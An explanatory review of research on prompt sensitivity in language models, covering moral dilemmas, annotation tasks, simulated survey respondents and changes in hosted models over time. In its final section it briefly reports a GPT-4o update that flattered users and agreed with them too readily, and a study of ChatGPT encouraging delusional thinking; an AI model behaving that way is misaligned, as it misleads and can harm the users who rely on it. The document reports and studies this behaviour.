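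A small average form effect can therefore mean either that the wording has little influence on a model's answers or just that the dilemmas were easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash, which ran only with reasoning on, had a form effect of −0.03, but it was close to undecided on just three of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 and still had almost no form effect with "yes" and "no". This is better evidence that those words have little influence on a model's answers, although GPT-5.4-mini's verdict attachment with letters was +0.22.

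Huang tested the formulas on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes-or-no answers. The predicted average effect of the word was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of only 0.20. The formulas may help explain averages, but researchers cannot use them to correct a model's answer to a particular dilemma.

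### Comparing these answers with people's

Huang includes the human choice rates from Cheung and colleagues for 19 of the dilemmas, but only as context, and did not set out to compare models with people. The people answered the original questions, while the models gave ratings on scales, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to measure how far apart models and people are.

Many studies that compare chatbots with people give the model exactly the question that people answered. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, kept the original wording, options and rating scale for ChatGPT and Sonnet. Its researchers acknowledged that models may favour options in certain positions or with certain labels, but kept the format because they wanted a direct comparison. That aim is reasonable, and changing the question only for the model would create a new difference between the groups.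 But identical wording does not guarantee that the question measures the same thing in both.

Suppose people and a model have the same stance on a dilemma, z = 0.10, but the form effect b is −0.05 for people and −0.50 for the model. Rearranging the two definitions gives p₊ = (1 + z + b)/2 and p₋ = (1 + z − b)/2.

| Question asked | Support among people | Support from the model | Apparent difference |
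|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" only | 52.5% | 30% | Model 22.5 points lower |
| "Do you oppose?" only | 57.5% | 80% | Model 22.5 points higher |
| Both, averaged | 55% | 55% | None |

A researcher who asked only one of the questions would find a large moral difference, and the direction of that difference would depend on which question they asked.

A fairer comparison would use both questions and both printed orders for people as well as the model, since people can react to wording too. Each participant would need to see only one version, chosen at random. The researchers could then report each group's stance and how much the form of the question affected its answers. Luna's results are a reason to add a version with neutral labels. Free-text answers could provide another check if the same coders classified the human and model responses without knowing their source. The test date also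 matters, because one of Huang's measures of order bias in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved between June and August 2026.

Removing the effect of a question's form on the answer is appropriate when a study examines a model's moral stance, but a model that stands in for human participants should show the same effect as people do.

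## Rewording the question for people as well as for models

A chatbot's answers can change with the wording of a question, and so can people's. Survey researchers have known for decades that respondents react to phrasing and to the order of the options. Even the yes-no bias in moral dilemmas appears in people, though more weakly than in chatbots. Prompt sensitivity is therefore a difference between models and people only if people who read the same variants change their answers less, or in another direction.

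Researchers often assume they know how people would react instead of testing it. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) warned against this and against assuming that everyone follows instructions in the same way.

### Response biases known from surveys

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at the comparison. It started with five effects that survey researchers had already documented in people.

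| Effect | What people tend to do |
|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agree with a statement, whatever its content |
| Allow/forbid asymmetry | Say that something should "not be allowed" more readily than that it should be "forbidden" |
| Response order | Choose options near the top of a written list |
| Odd/even scale | Choose the middle option if there is one, but pick a side if there is not |
| Opinion floating | Move from the middle option to "don't know" when the survey offers both |

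The researchers wrote pairs of questions that should produce each effect and gave them to nine models, including several versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some models showed some of the same effects as people, but every model also behaved in ways that people do not, such as shifting significantly in the opposite direction. The Llama 2 versions trained only to continue text reacted more to the changes to the questions than the chat versions did.

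The researchers also added typing errors, such as swapped letters, which people can usually read past. These errors changed the models' answers, including those of models whose answers had shifted the same way people's do on a known effect. The chat versions of Llama 2 were more affected than the versions without chat training. A model can therefore appear to share a human bias when it is just sensitive to changes in the text generally.

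Tjuatja and colleagues collected no new data from people. They relied on earlier research for the direction of each effect and for the assumption that typing errors make little difference to people's answers, so they could not compare how far people's and models' answers shifted on the same questions. The models they tested are also several generations old, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

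### The same instructions for annotators and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, collected new answers from people and models on annotation tasks, which involve attaching labels to short texts. The models did four tasks: rating how offensive a text is, rating how polite it is, detecting irony and choosing one of 13 emotion labels. People did the offensiveness and emotion tasks.

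For each task, Li and colleagues wrote a base prompt and about 40 variants. They expected changes such as synonyms, capital letters, typing errors and reordered labels to make little difference to people. They expected changes such as different labels, added definitions or a request for a confidence score to matter more.

Five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters labelled each text 100 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. For the human part, the researchers used ten prompts per task, including the base prompt, and about a tenth of the texts. Ten Americans labelled each text under each prompt. Each person saw only one version of the prompt per task and labelled 20 texts, plus two as attention checks. The total cost of £2,400 implies roughly 1,400 completed surveys.

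The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each variant moved the answers from those under the base prompt. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't show that people are more sensitive to wording. Most of the human figure must come from chance differences between the small groups compared, which had ten people each. Even replacing "or" with "and" before the last offensiveness label gave 0.31 for people, though hardly anyone would judge a text differently because of that word. The same change gave 0.10 or less for every model.

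Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether each variant changed people's answers more than chance would. The table combines those results (at the 5% significance level) with the average divergence across the five models.

| Change to the prompt | Offensiveness, models | Offensiveness, people | Emotion, models | Emotion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | 0.47 | Significant | Not tested | Not tested |
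| Different labels | 0.33 | Significant | 0.42 | Significant |
| Confidence score requested | 0.35 | Significant | 0.16 | Not significant |
| Labels in another order | 0.27 | Significant | 0.21 | Not significant |
| Definitions added | 0.27 | Significant | 0.11 | Not significant |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | Not significant | 0.15 | Not significant |
| Misspelt labels | 0.23 | Not significant | 0.25 | Significant |
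| Explanation requested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.18 | Not significant |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | Not significant | 0.07 | Significant |
| "And" instead of "or" | 0.06 | Not significant | 0.03 | Not significant |

Using different answer labels changed the responses of both people and models. Some of that shift would occur even if the texts were judged consistently, because five labels and a seven-point scale cannot produce the same distribution. Capital letters are the clearest example of a change that affected only the models. The request to be careful hardly affected the models but did change people's emotion labels.

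Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. Their tests only partly support this. Reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels significantly changed which emotions people chose. The kind of misspelling may matter, because the offensiveness labels only lost a final "e", whereas "pride" became "pried", a different word. The research group's news item, BamNLP's *Two papers published at AACL-IJCNLP 2025*, goes further and reports that people are not susceptible to the same type of changes, although new labels changed the answers of both people and models.

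With ten people per text, the human tests could easily miss a small effect. They also treat the labels for different texts as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts, and this can make a difference look more certain than it is. With 18 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no variant had any effect.

People's average divergence also varied much less from one variant to another than the models', with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.14. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people are less sensitive to the instructions. But they had picked six of the nine variants for each task because these had caused the largest, middling or smallest changes in the models. This guaranteed a wide spread for the models but not for people. A fairer comparison would use variants chosen without looking at either group's answers, ten answers drawn at random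 from each model's 100, and the same test for both groups.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

A model can also fail by changing its answers too little. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short moral scenarios from a set of 464 on which Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of .95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. They changed a few letters or words in each scenario to change its meaning. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

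The 374 participants rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers gave both sets to four models, ten times each. This table shows some of the average ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini.

| Original scenario | Reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
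| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | On an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, all four models agreed almost perfectly with people. On the reworded ones, the agreement was much weaker.

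| | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .99 | .61 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed, while those of Llama and Centaur changed a little over half as much as people's. Centaur did about as well as the original Llama model, so its training on human choices made almost no difference here. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond to similarity in wording rather than in meaning. That fits GPT-4o-mini's results better than Llama's or Centaur's. For these two models, the correlation between ratings before and after rewording did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests, although a separate regression found that they reacted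 differently from people.

The human average of 2.20 also needs care because several reworded scenarios are absurd. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens. People rated it −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.47, so they disagreed widely or did not know what to make of it. A move from −3 towards zero can reflect confusion as well as a new moral judgement. The prisoner scenario is better evidence because both versions make sense and the average changed sign.

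A model might also correct "shave" to "shame", taking it for a typing error. The instructions were meant to prevent this by warning both people and models that odd words were not mistakes. Still, the example shows that changing one letter can be irrelevant in some sentences but reverse the meaning of others, so researchers should not simply reward models for ignoring small changes in spelling.

### Stability and movement

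A comparison therefore needs two tests. Answers should stay about as stable as people's when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and they should move about as much as people's when the meaning changes. In both tests, people and models need to receive the same variants. Suppose that a study finds these average changes on the nine-point scale used by Schröder and colleagues (the figures are invented):

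| | New wording, same meaning | Similar wording, new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 2.2 |

A researcher who ran only the stability test would conclude that Model A behaves like people, although it hardly reacts to any change. Running only the movement test would lead to the same conclusion about Model B, which reacts to every change. Tjuatja and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly examined changes that keep the subject of the question the same, while Schröder and colleagues examined only changes in meaning. None of the three studies ran both tests on the same items.

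The two groups' shifts also have to be compared directly. Finding a significant shift in the model and no significant shift in people does not show that the shifts differ, especially if the model supplied ten times as many answers. The relevant quantity is

difference in shift = (model's new rating − model's old rating) − (people's new rating − people's old rating)

together with its uncertainty. In the scenario about traps, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 2.37 points and people's by 4.02, so the difference is −1.65. The model did respond to the change from cats to rats, but less than people did, and its rating remained negative.

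The calculation should keep the direction of each shift and treat each item separately. If people's ratings rise by two points on one scenario and fall by two on another, while the model's do the reverse, both groups have an average absolute change of two points. Averaging absolute changes also counts random noise as change, which is why people had a high average divergence in the annotation study.

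A model may also show no shift because the test was too easy or too hard for it. *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026) found that models, like people, did worse on difficult sentences than on simpler baseline versions, except for weak models, which did badly on both, and very strong ones, which did well on both. This cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's moral ratings, which were close to the ends of the scale but could still have moved towards the middle.

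More recent models can still fail to react to a change in meaning. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, on scenarios in which a change of context should change the answer. The average failure rate was 32.4% on safety scenarios and 15.1% on everyday common-sense questions. The gap between the two rates ranged from less than one percentage point for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Without human answers to the same scenarios, these figures do not measure how far the models are from people.

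It is hard to decide whether two versions of a question mean the same thing, as the dispute over the trolley wordings showed. People's answers alone cannot settle it, because people respond differently to "not allow" and "forbid" even though the two are logically equivalent. One solution is to ask people who do not take the test whether the versions mean the same thing. Researchers can then sort the variants before anyone sees the results.

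### When identical wording is unequal treatment

People and a model can receive the same text and still have different information. In many psychology experiments, participants first complete practice trials and learn whether they were right. A model that receives only the written instructions lacks that experience. By contrast, the models had extra help in the study by Schröder and colleagues. The prompt, following Dillion and colleagues, included examples of moral scenarios with ratings, while the description of the human survey mentions none. The examples might have taught the models how to use the scale, or drawn their ratings towards those of familiar scenarios.

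The annotation study matched the instructions more closely, but other conditions still differed. People labelled 20 texts in a row, so they could compare one text with the next. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some may also have stopped reading the prompt once they knew the task, which would make people look less sensitive to wording than they are. Everyone in the offensiveness survey first saw a warning that the content might be offensive, while the models saw such a warning only in one of the prompt variants.

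Layout can matter too. Tjuatja and colleagues added letters to the answer options so that models could reply with a single letter, which makes scoring easier but can bias the answers. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey and found that the order and labels of the options governed the answers. Models favoured options labelled "A", for example. If people see the same options without letters, the labels may explain part of the difference between the groups.

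The same change in wording can also give people and models different tasks if they answer in different ways. A person can click on a misspelt option, whereas a model has to write it out. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run even though its logic was sound. A scoring program could similarly reject a model's answer because of its spelling, even though the model had made the same choice as before.

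Researchers should match what people and the model know and have to do, even if this requires different wording for each. If people have practice trials with feedback, the model's prompt can contain the same trials and feedback. If the model needs lettered options, people can have them too, with the order randomised for both groups. If people rate 20 texts in sequence, the model can receive them in one conversation, in the same order.

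Some of these choices have drawbacks. A long conversation makes the model's answers depend on one another, and worked examples may reveal more to the model than practice trials revealed to people. Researchers can run the model with and without the added material and report both results. If the gap between the model and people changes substantially from one run to the other, the set-up accounts for part of it.

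## Simulated survey respondents: the same prompt in April, June and July 2023

Argyle and colleagues popularised the use of chatbots as simulated survey respondents in 2023 with an encouraging study of American voters. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) then studied the ChatGPT models of 2023, varying how they described each person, how they worded the instructions and when they ran the survey. The averages resembled those of human respondents, but much of what a survey researcher would calculate next did not. One of their early conclusions also weakened when they sent the same prompt again three months later. Their *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* contains the prompts and many further results.

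### From a survey record to a prompt

The American National Election Studies (ANES) survey Americans around presidential elections. On the surveys' feeling thermometer questions, respondents rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 meaning neither.

Bisbee and colleagues wrote a persona prompt, a description of the person the model should imitate, for each of 7,530 people who had answered a survey in 2016 or 2020. A program filled in a template with the year and ten facts from the person's survey record: age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. One persona was a 29-year-old married white man with a high school diploma and an income of $80,000, a conservative registered Republican who frequently followed politics.

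The researchers then instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer from this person's perspective, using only the political knowledge he would have. They asked it to rate 16 groups, including the two parties, Muslims, Christians and immigrants, and to give a short explanation and a level of confidence for each. They ran every persona 30 times at a temperature of 1, which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

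### Similar averages, too little variation

For every group, the average simulated rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups was roughly the same. This is a loose standard, because the standard deviation measures how much individual people differ. If it is 25 points, a simulated average can differ from the human average by 25 points and still meet the standard, whereas random sampling would typically move the average of 7,530 people by only about 0.3 points.

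The errors were larger within the parties. Simulated Democrats rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points.

The simulated ratings were also only about 40% as variable as people's. Bisbee and colleagues used a single simulated answer per person for this comparison, so averaging the 30 runs did not cause the lower spread. Lower temperatures reduced the spread further, and temperatures above 1 produced gibberish or answers in the wrong format.

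Real people with the same age, income and politics still disagree, for reasons that no survey record contains. The model had only the record, and the middle 80% of its 30 answers for one persona and one group usually covered just 10 to 20 points.

### A study with 33 participants

Researchers sometimes use simulated answers to plan a human study, for example to decide how many people to recruit. Bisbee and colleagues worked through a case about polarisation, measured as how much warmer party supporters feel towards their own side than towards the other. In 2012 this gap averaged 47.4 points. The question was how many people a researcher would need to detect that it had changed since then. The approximate formula is

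participants ≈ ((1.96 + 2.33) × standard deviation / change)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 2.33 to a 99% chance of detecting the change. The results below include a slight correction for small samples.

| Source of the estimates | Change since 2012 | Standard deviation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES respondents | +7.8 | 31.4 | 299 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12.5 | 16.1 | 33 |
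| Falcon-40B, an open-weight model | −17.5 | 19.9 | 26 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo overestimated the change and underestimated the variation, and both errors reduce the calculated sample size. The calculation would have given about 80 people if only the standard deviation had been wrong, and about 118 if only the change had been wrong. A researcher who trusted the simulation and recruited 33 people would detect the real change only about 28% of the time.

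Falcon's estimate had the wrong sign, since its simulated partisans were less polarised than people in 2012. But it implied a sample size close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so a planner who looked only at sample size would not notice the error.

### Which traits go with which opinions

Political scientists often use regression to study how opinions relate to people's characteristics. Regression estimates how much a rating changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same, and each estimate is called a coefficient. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and the simulated ratings, for 11 groups in each of the two survey years.

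The two versions differed significantly for 48% of the coefficients, and 32% of those (about 15% of all coefficients) had opposite signs. The effects of ideology matched best, while the effects of party were too strong and those of most other characteristics matched much worse.

For example, older Americans are more likely to be conservative, so on average they feel cooler towards the Democratic Party. Among people with the same ideology, party, income and other characteristics, older people felt no cooler in 2016 and, if anything, slightly warmer in 2020. The simulated older respondents were still cooler than simulated younger ones with the same characteristics. GPT-3.5 Turbo had reproduced the overall association between age and party but not the relationships behind it.

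The missing variation also makes weak relationships look certain. In 2020, voter registration had a marginally significant link with people's ratings of one group out of 11, but in the simulated data the link was significant for nine.

### Adding information and changing the wording

Bisbee and colleagues compared three persona prompts. One included only demographic facts, such as age, race and income, and another included only political facts, such as ideology and party. The full version included both.

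The political prompt was about as accurate as the full one. Without the political facts, errors rose sharply for the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims, but changed little for racial groups and other religious groups. A straight line fitted to the results shows how much the model had lost. With the full prompt, the line predicts a simulated rating of about 20 for someone who gave a group 0 and about 83 for someone who gave it 100. With demographics alone, the predictions are 46 and 55, so the simulated ratings hardly depended on what the real person thought. (Even an ideal simulation would not reach 0 and 100, because people with identical personas give different ratings.)

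This large effect of the prompt isn't prompt sensitivity in the sense used here, because someone's party is relevant to how they feel about Republicans. A human guessing their feelings would also do better knowing their party.

The researchers also tried a change closer to mere rewording, beginning the prompt with "I am" instead of "You are". A reviewer had pointed out that people overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that a model told "You are a Republican" might copy this mistake. The new prompt exaggerated polarisation less, and simulated partisans were no longer too cold towards the opposite ideology. But the average error grew for every group except liberals and Muslims, so a researcher who chose the wording by how well it reproduced polarisation would have chosen the less accurate prompt.

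Differences other than the first-person wording could have affected the results of this test. The first-person prompt, as printed, also lacks the instructions to answer from the person's perspective and to use only that person's political knowledge. The supplement dates the run to June in one place and to 5 July in another, and OpenAI updated the model between those dates. The update alone is unlikely to explain the first-person prompt's lower accuracy, because its errors were also larger than those in the July run of the original prompt.

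### Three runs of one prompt

To study change over time, Bisbee and colleagues used their first, shorter prompt. It described 1,440 invented people living in 2019, one for every combination of four ages, three racial groups, two genders, five incomes, four levels of education and three party affiliations, but left out ideology and interest in politics. They collected 20 answers for each invented person in mid-April, mid-June and early July 2023, using the model alias gpt-3.5-turbo each time.

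They then plotted the later ratings against the April ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that a rating 10 points higher in April was also 10 points higher, on average, in the later run. Sampling would normally make the slope a little less than 1 even if the model had not changed. The June slope was 0.93, which was not significantly different from the result of a placebo test based on random samples of the April data.

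The July line was clearly flatter. The coldest April ratings had become warmer, and the warmest somewhat cooler. Across all personas and groups, 48% of ratings were higher in July and 27% were lower, with differences of up to 50 points.

When Bisbee and colleagues looked at Democrats, Independents and Republicans separately, the correlation between the April and July ratings was close to zero. The model update may not be the only reason. If a model gives all simulated Democrats nearly the same rating plus some random variation, two runs will be almost uncorrelated within that party even if the model hasn't changed. The within-party correlation between April and June would show how much of the result comes from sampling.

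The change also affected the study's main conclusion. In the April data, the difference between ratings of Democrats and Republicans was about 6.5 times as large as among real people, and the researchers' initial analysis centred on this exaggeration. Most later versions still exaggerated the difference, but less, and the amount varied between groups and personas. The researchers moved the finding to the supplement and focused the published paper on other problems.

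### What the July run shows about the cause

Bisbee and colleagues date the update to 25 June. OpenAI announced on 13 June, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), that undated names such as gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to a new version on 27 June. Both dates fall between the June and July runs. The June results resembled those from April but the July results did not, so the update is the most likely cause of the change.

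The researchers could not tell which part of the update mattered. They suggested that further training on human feedback might have discouraged the coldest ratings, or that OpenAI had added new training material. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that the new version followed the system message, which contained the persona, more reliably. This could also explain the change, though it is not obvious why closer attention to the persona would make the ratings milder.

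In July, users could still request the old snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, by name, so another run could have tested whether the update was responsible. If the old snapshot had still given April's answers while the alias did not, the new version would have been the cause. If both had changed, the cause would more likely have been in the serving layer. The test would not have shown what OpenAI had changed in the model.

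### Accuracy in newer models

Bisbee and colleagues also ran GPT-4 in July 2023, with one answer per person for four political groups, and found no clear improvement. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, extended the comparison to many later models. The abstract of their January draft mentions 18 models, but the tables list about 30. The models answered 30 policy questions as if they were respondents to a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans.

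The table shows how often five of the models matched a person's answer and how far, in percentage points, they were from the true level of support for a policy. The second column is an average over the 30 questions, and the party columns are medians.

| Model | Individual answers correct | Error, everyone | Error, Democrats | Error, Independents | Error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9% | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
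| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 10.2 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5% | 14.0 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.0% | 9.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the highest individual accuracy, only about two points above GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 mini did better on Republicans but worse on Independents and on the public as a whole. Most of the newer commercial models in the draft are small, cheap versions, so the results do not show what the companies' strongest models can do.

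Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo do not support this example. The average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.5 for Republicans overall, so the model seems to do badly on Republicans in general.

### Whether wording still matters

In the same draft, Shor and colleagues ran a purer test of rewording than the change of pronoun. They kept the content of each persona and shuffled the order of the facts 100 times for 200 respondents. The highest and lowest levels of support were 6 to 20 percentage points apart, depending on the question. Support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

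These ranges span the two most extreme of 100 runs. The standard deviation across runs was much smaller, at 1 to 4 points, and some of that may be chance. With 200 sampled answers, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points on the abortion question. The observed figure was 4.0, so the order had some effect there. On most of the other questions, sampling alone could in principle explain the variation. Sending one fixed order 100 times would show how much was chance. The test used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is not evidence about newer models.

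In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) gave the full persona prompt and all 7,530 personas from the 2024 study to ten newer open-weight models and varied the layout of the questionnaire. They asked the 16 questions in separate conversations, one by one in a single conversation, or all at once.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the average error on an individual rating was between 17.7 and 18.2 points in all three layouts. The distribution of its ratings within groups of the same gender, race and ideology was about 8% closer to people's when the model received all the questions at once rather than separately. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the distribution was about a third closer. Layout therefore mattered less for the larger model, although its errors remained large. Presenting the questions together also changes more than their appearance, because the model can then make its answers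 consistent with one another.

### Whether newer models restore the missing variation

A model can score well in a survey comparison by giving everyone the same answer. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated the 1,482 respondents to a 2024 Chilean survey. They tried 13 models on one question about the economy, then tested four of them on 16 questions. They describe the results on trust in institutions as excellent. The best results were for trust in political parties, where GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each had an accuracy of 0.940, a precision of 0.883 and an F1 score of 0.911.

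These are the figures a program would get by giving the majority answer for every person. If 94% of people choose that answer, accuracy is 0.94. Precision weighted by each answer's frequency is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.88, and the F1 score is 0.91. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores for trust in Congress fit the same pattern. The models therefore probably got their highest scores when all the simulated respondents gave the same answer.

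González-Bustamante and colleagues compared personas with and without political interest and ideology, but did not test rewording. On the economic question, adding these facts raised accuracy for five of the 13 models, lowered it for seven and left one unchanged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The benefit of political facts in the American study therefore does not extend to every question and country.

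Asking for more variation does not seem to help much. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), researchers told six models to use the whole scale and to answer with the natural variability of a real person, but the simulated answers still differed from human ones. The gap also remained when the prompt included three real people's answers. Changing the temperature had no detectable effect on the main score, though with 30 respondents per condition the researchers could have missed a modest one.

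Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked at whole people instead of single questions. They treated each respondent's 100 answers as a point and measured the distance from every real person to the nearest simulated one:

coverage gap = distance from people to simulated respondents / distance from people to other people

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure depends mostly on the people the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would. The instructions, the persona format and the order of the facts varied across respondents to reduce the influence of any one wording.

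On the 2024 ANES, six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37. A program that drew each answer at random from the human percentages, independently of the same person's other answers, scored 1.25. A statistical model that also reproduced how pairs of questions were related scored 1.09. Both had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people whose answers they were meant to match.

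Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents close to typical people but did not cover unusual ones, which resembles the loss of spread in 2023. GPT-5.4 nano also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Using larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning, or a full record of earlier answers brought some scores close to or below those of the random program, but no setting matched the statistical model.

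## Same model name, different dates: how hosted models change

A model update probably explains why the simulated survey ratings changed between April and July 2023. OpenAI had announced that it would point the alias to a new version between those dates. The cause is often harder to find. A hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, can behave differently under the same name for several reasons, and two runs can differ even when nothing has changed.

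### Prime numbers in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks at a temperature of 0.1. In one task, the model had to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all the test numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

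Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that such a test cannot measure ability. If every number in the test is prime, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. If it later switches to always answering "no", its score falls to 0%, which looks like a decline in ability even though the model never checked whether the numbers were prime.

The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version of GPT-4 called 488 of the primes and 499 of the composites composite, so it recognised only 12 primes, or 2.4%, the same share as in the first version of the paper. The March figure for composites in the table is a calculation that assumes accuracy on primes was still 97.6%.

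| GPT-4 version | Primes only | Composites only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

A researcher who had tested only composites would have reported a large improvement.

The objection explains only part of the change. Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on the balanced test, and the March version scored higher, so it was doing more than guessing. Its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning when asked to. That matters to anyone who relied on the prompt, but it does not show that the model had lost the ability to do the task.

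GPT-4 also got worse at counting "happy numbers", which reach 1 if one repeatedly adds up the squares of their digits. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks. Part of its gain on primes came from a change in the order of its answers. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion, which the scoring counted as wrong.

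Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so researchers could choose either one. Only someone who used the undated alias would have moved from one version to the other without choosing to.

### What can change behind a name

A new snapshot is only one possible cause. The table lists the main causes and whether a researcher can avoid each one by requesting a dated snapshot.

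| Cause | What changes | Does a dated snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider moves an alias | The model's weights | Yes |
| The provider edits its standing instructions or filters | The text and checks around the model | No |
| The provider changes how reasoning is triggered | How much the model writes before answering | Not reliably |
| A serving fault | The handling of some requests | No |
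| Numerical variation | Rounding in the calculation | No |

A company can update the model on its chat website and withdraw the update within days. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Anyone who tested GPT-4o's opinions on the website that weekend may have measured a version that was available for only a few days.

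A hosted model's instructions and filters can matter as much as its weights. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played a troubled user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded every reply. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the website and through the API, using model names that OpenAI says are for evaluating the website's models.

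ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was almost twice as intense through the API as on the website. On the website, it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference, in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues assume that the API and the website use the same underlying model. If they are right, the differences come from the layers OpenAI adds around the model, and the company could produce similar differences over time by editing those layers.

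Serving faults usually affect only some requests. In September 2025 Anthropic described three overlapping faults from the previous weeks. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply. The third, a compiler error, affected how the software picked out the most probable tokens.

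A fault that affects only some requests is hard to recognise in survey data. Suppose a model normally answers "yes" 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time when a request goes to a faulty server. If 16% of requests go there, the overall share of "yes" answers is 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 20%, or 53.6%. This looks like a modest change of opinion, and most of the answers are normal.

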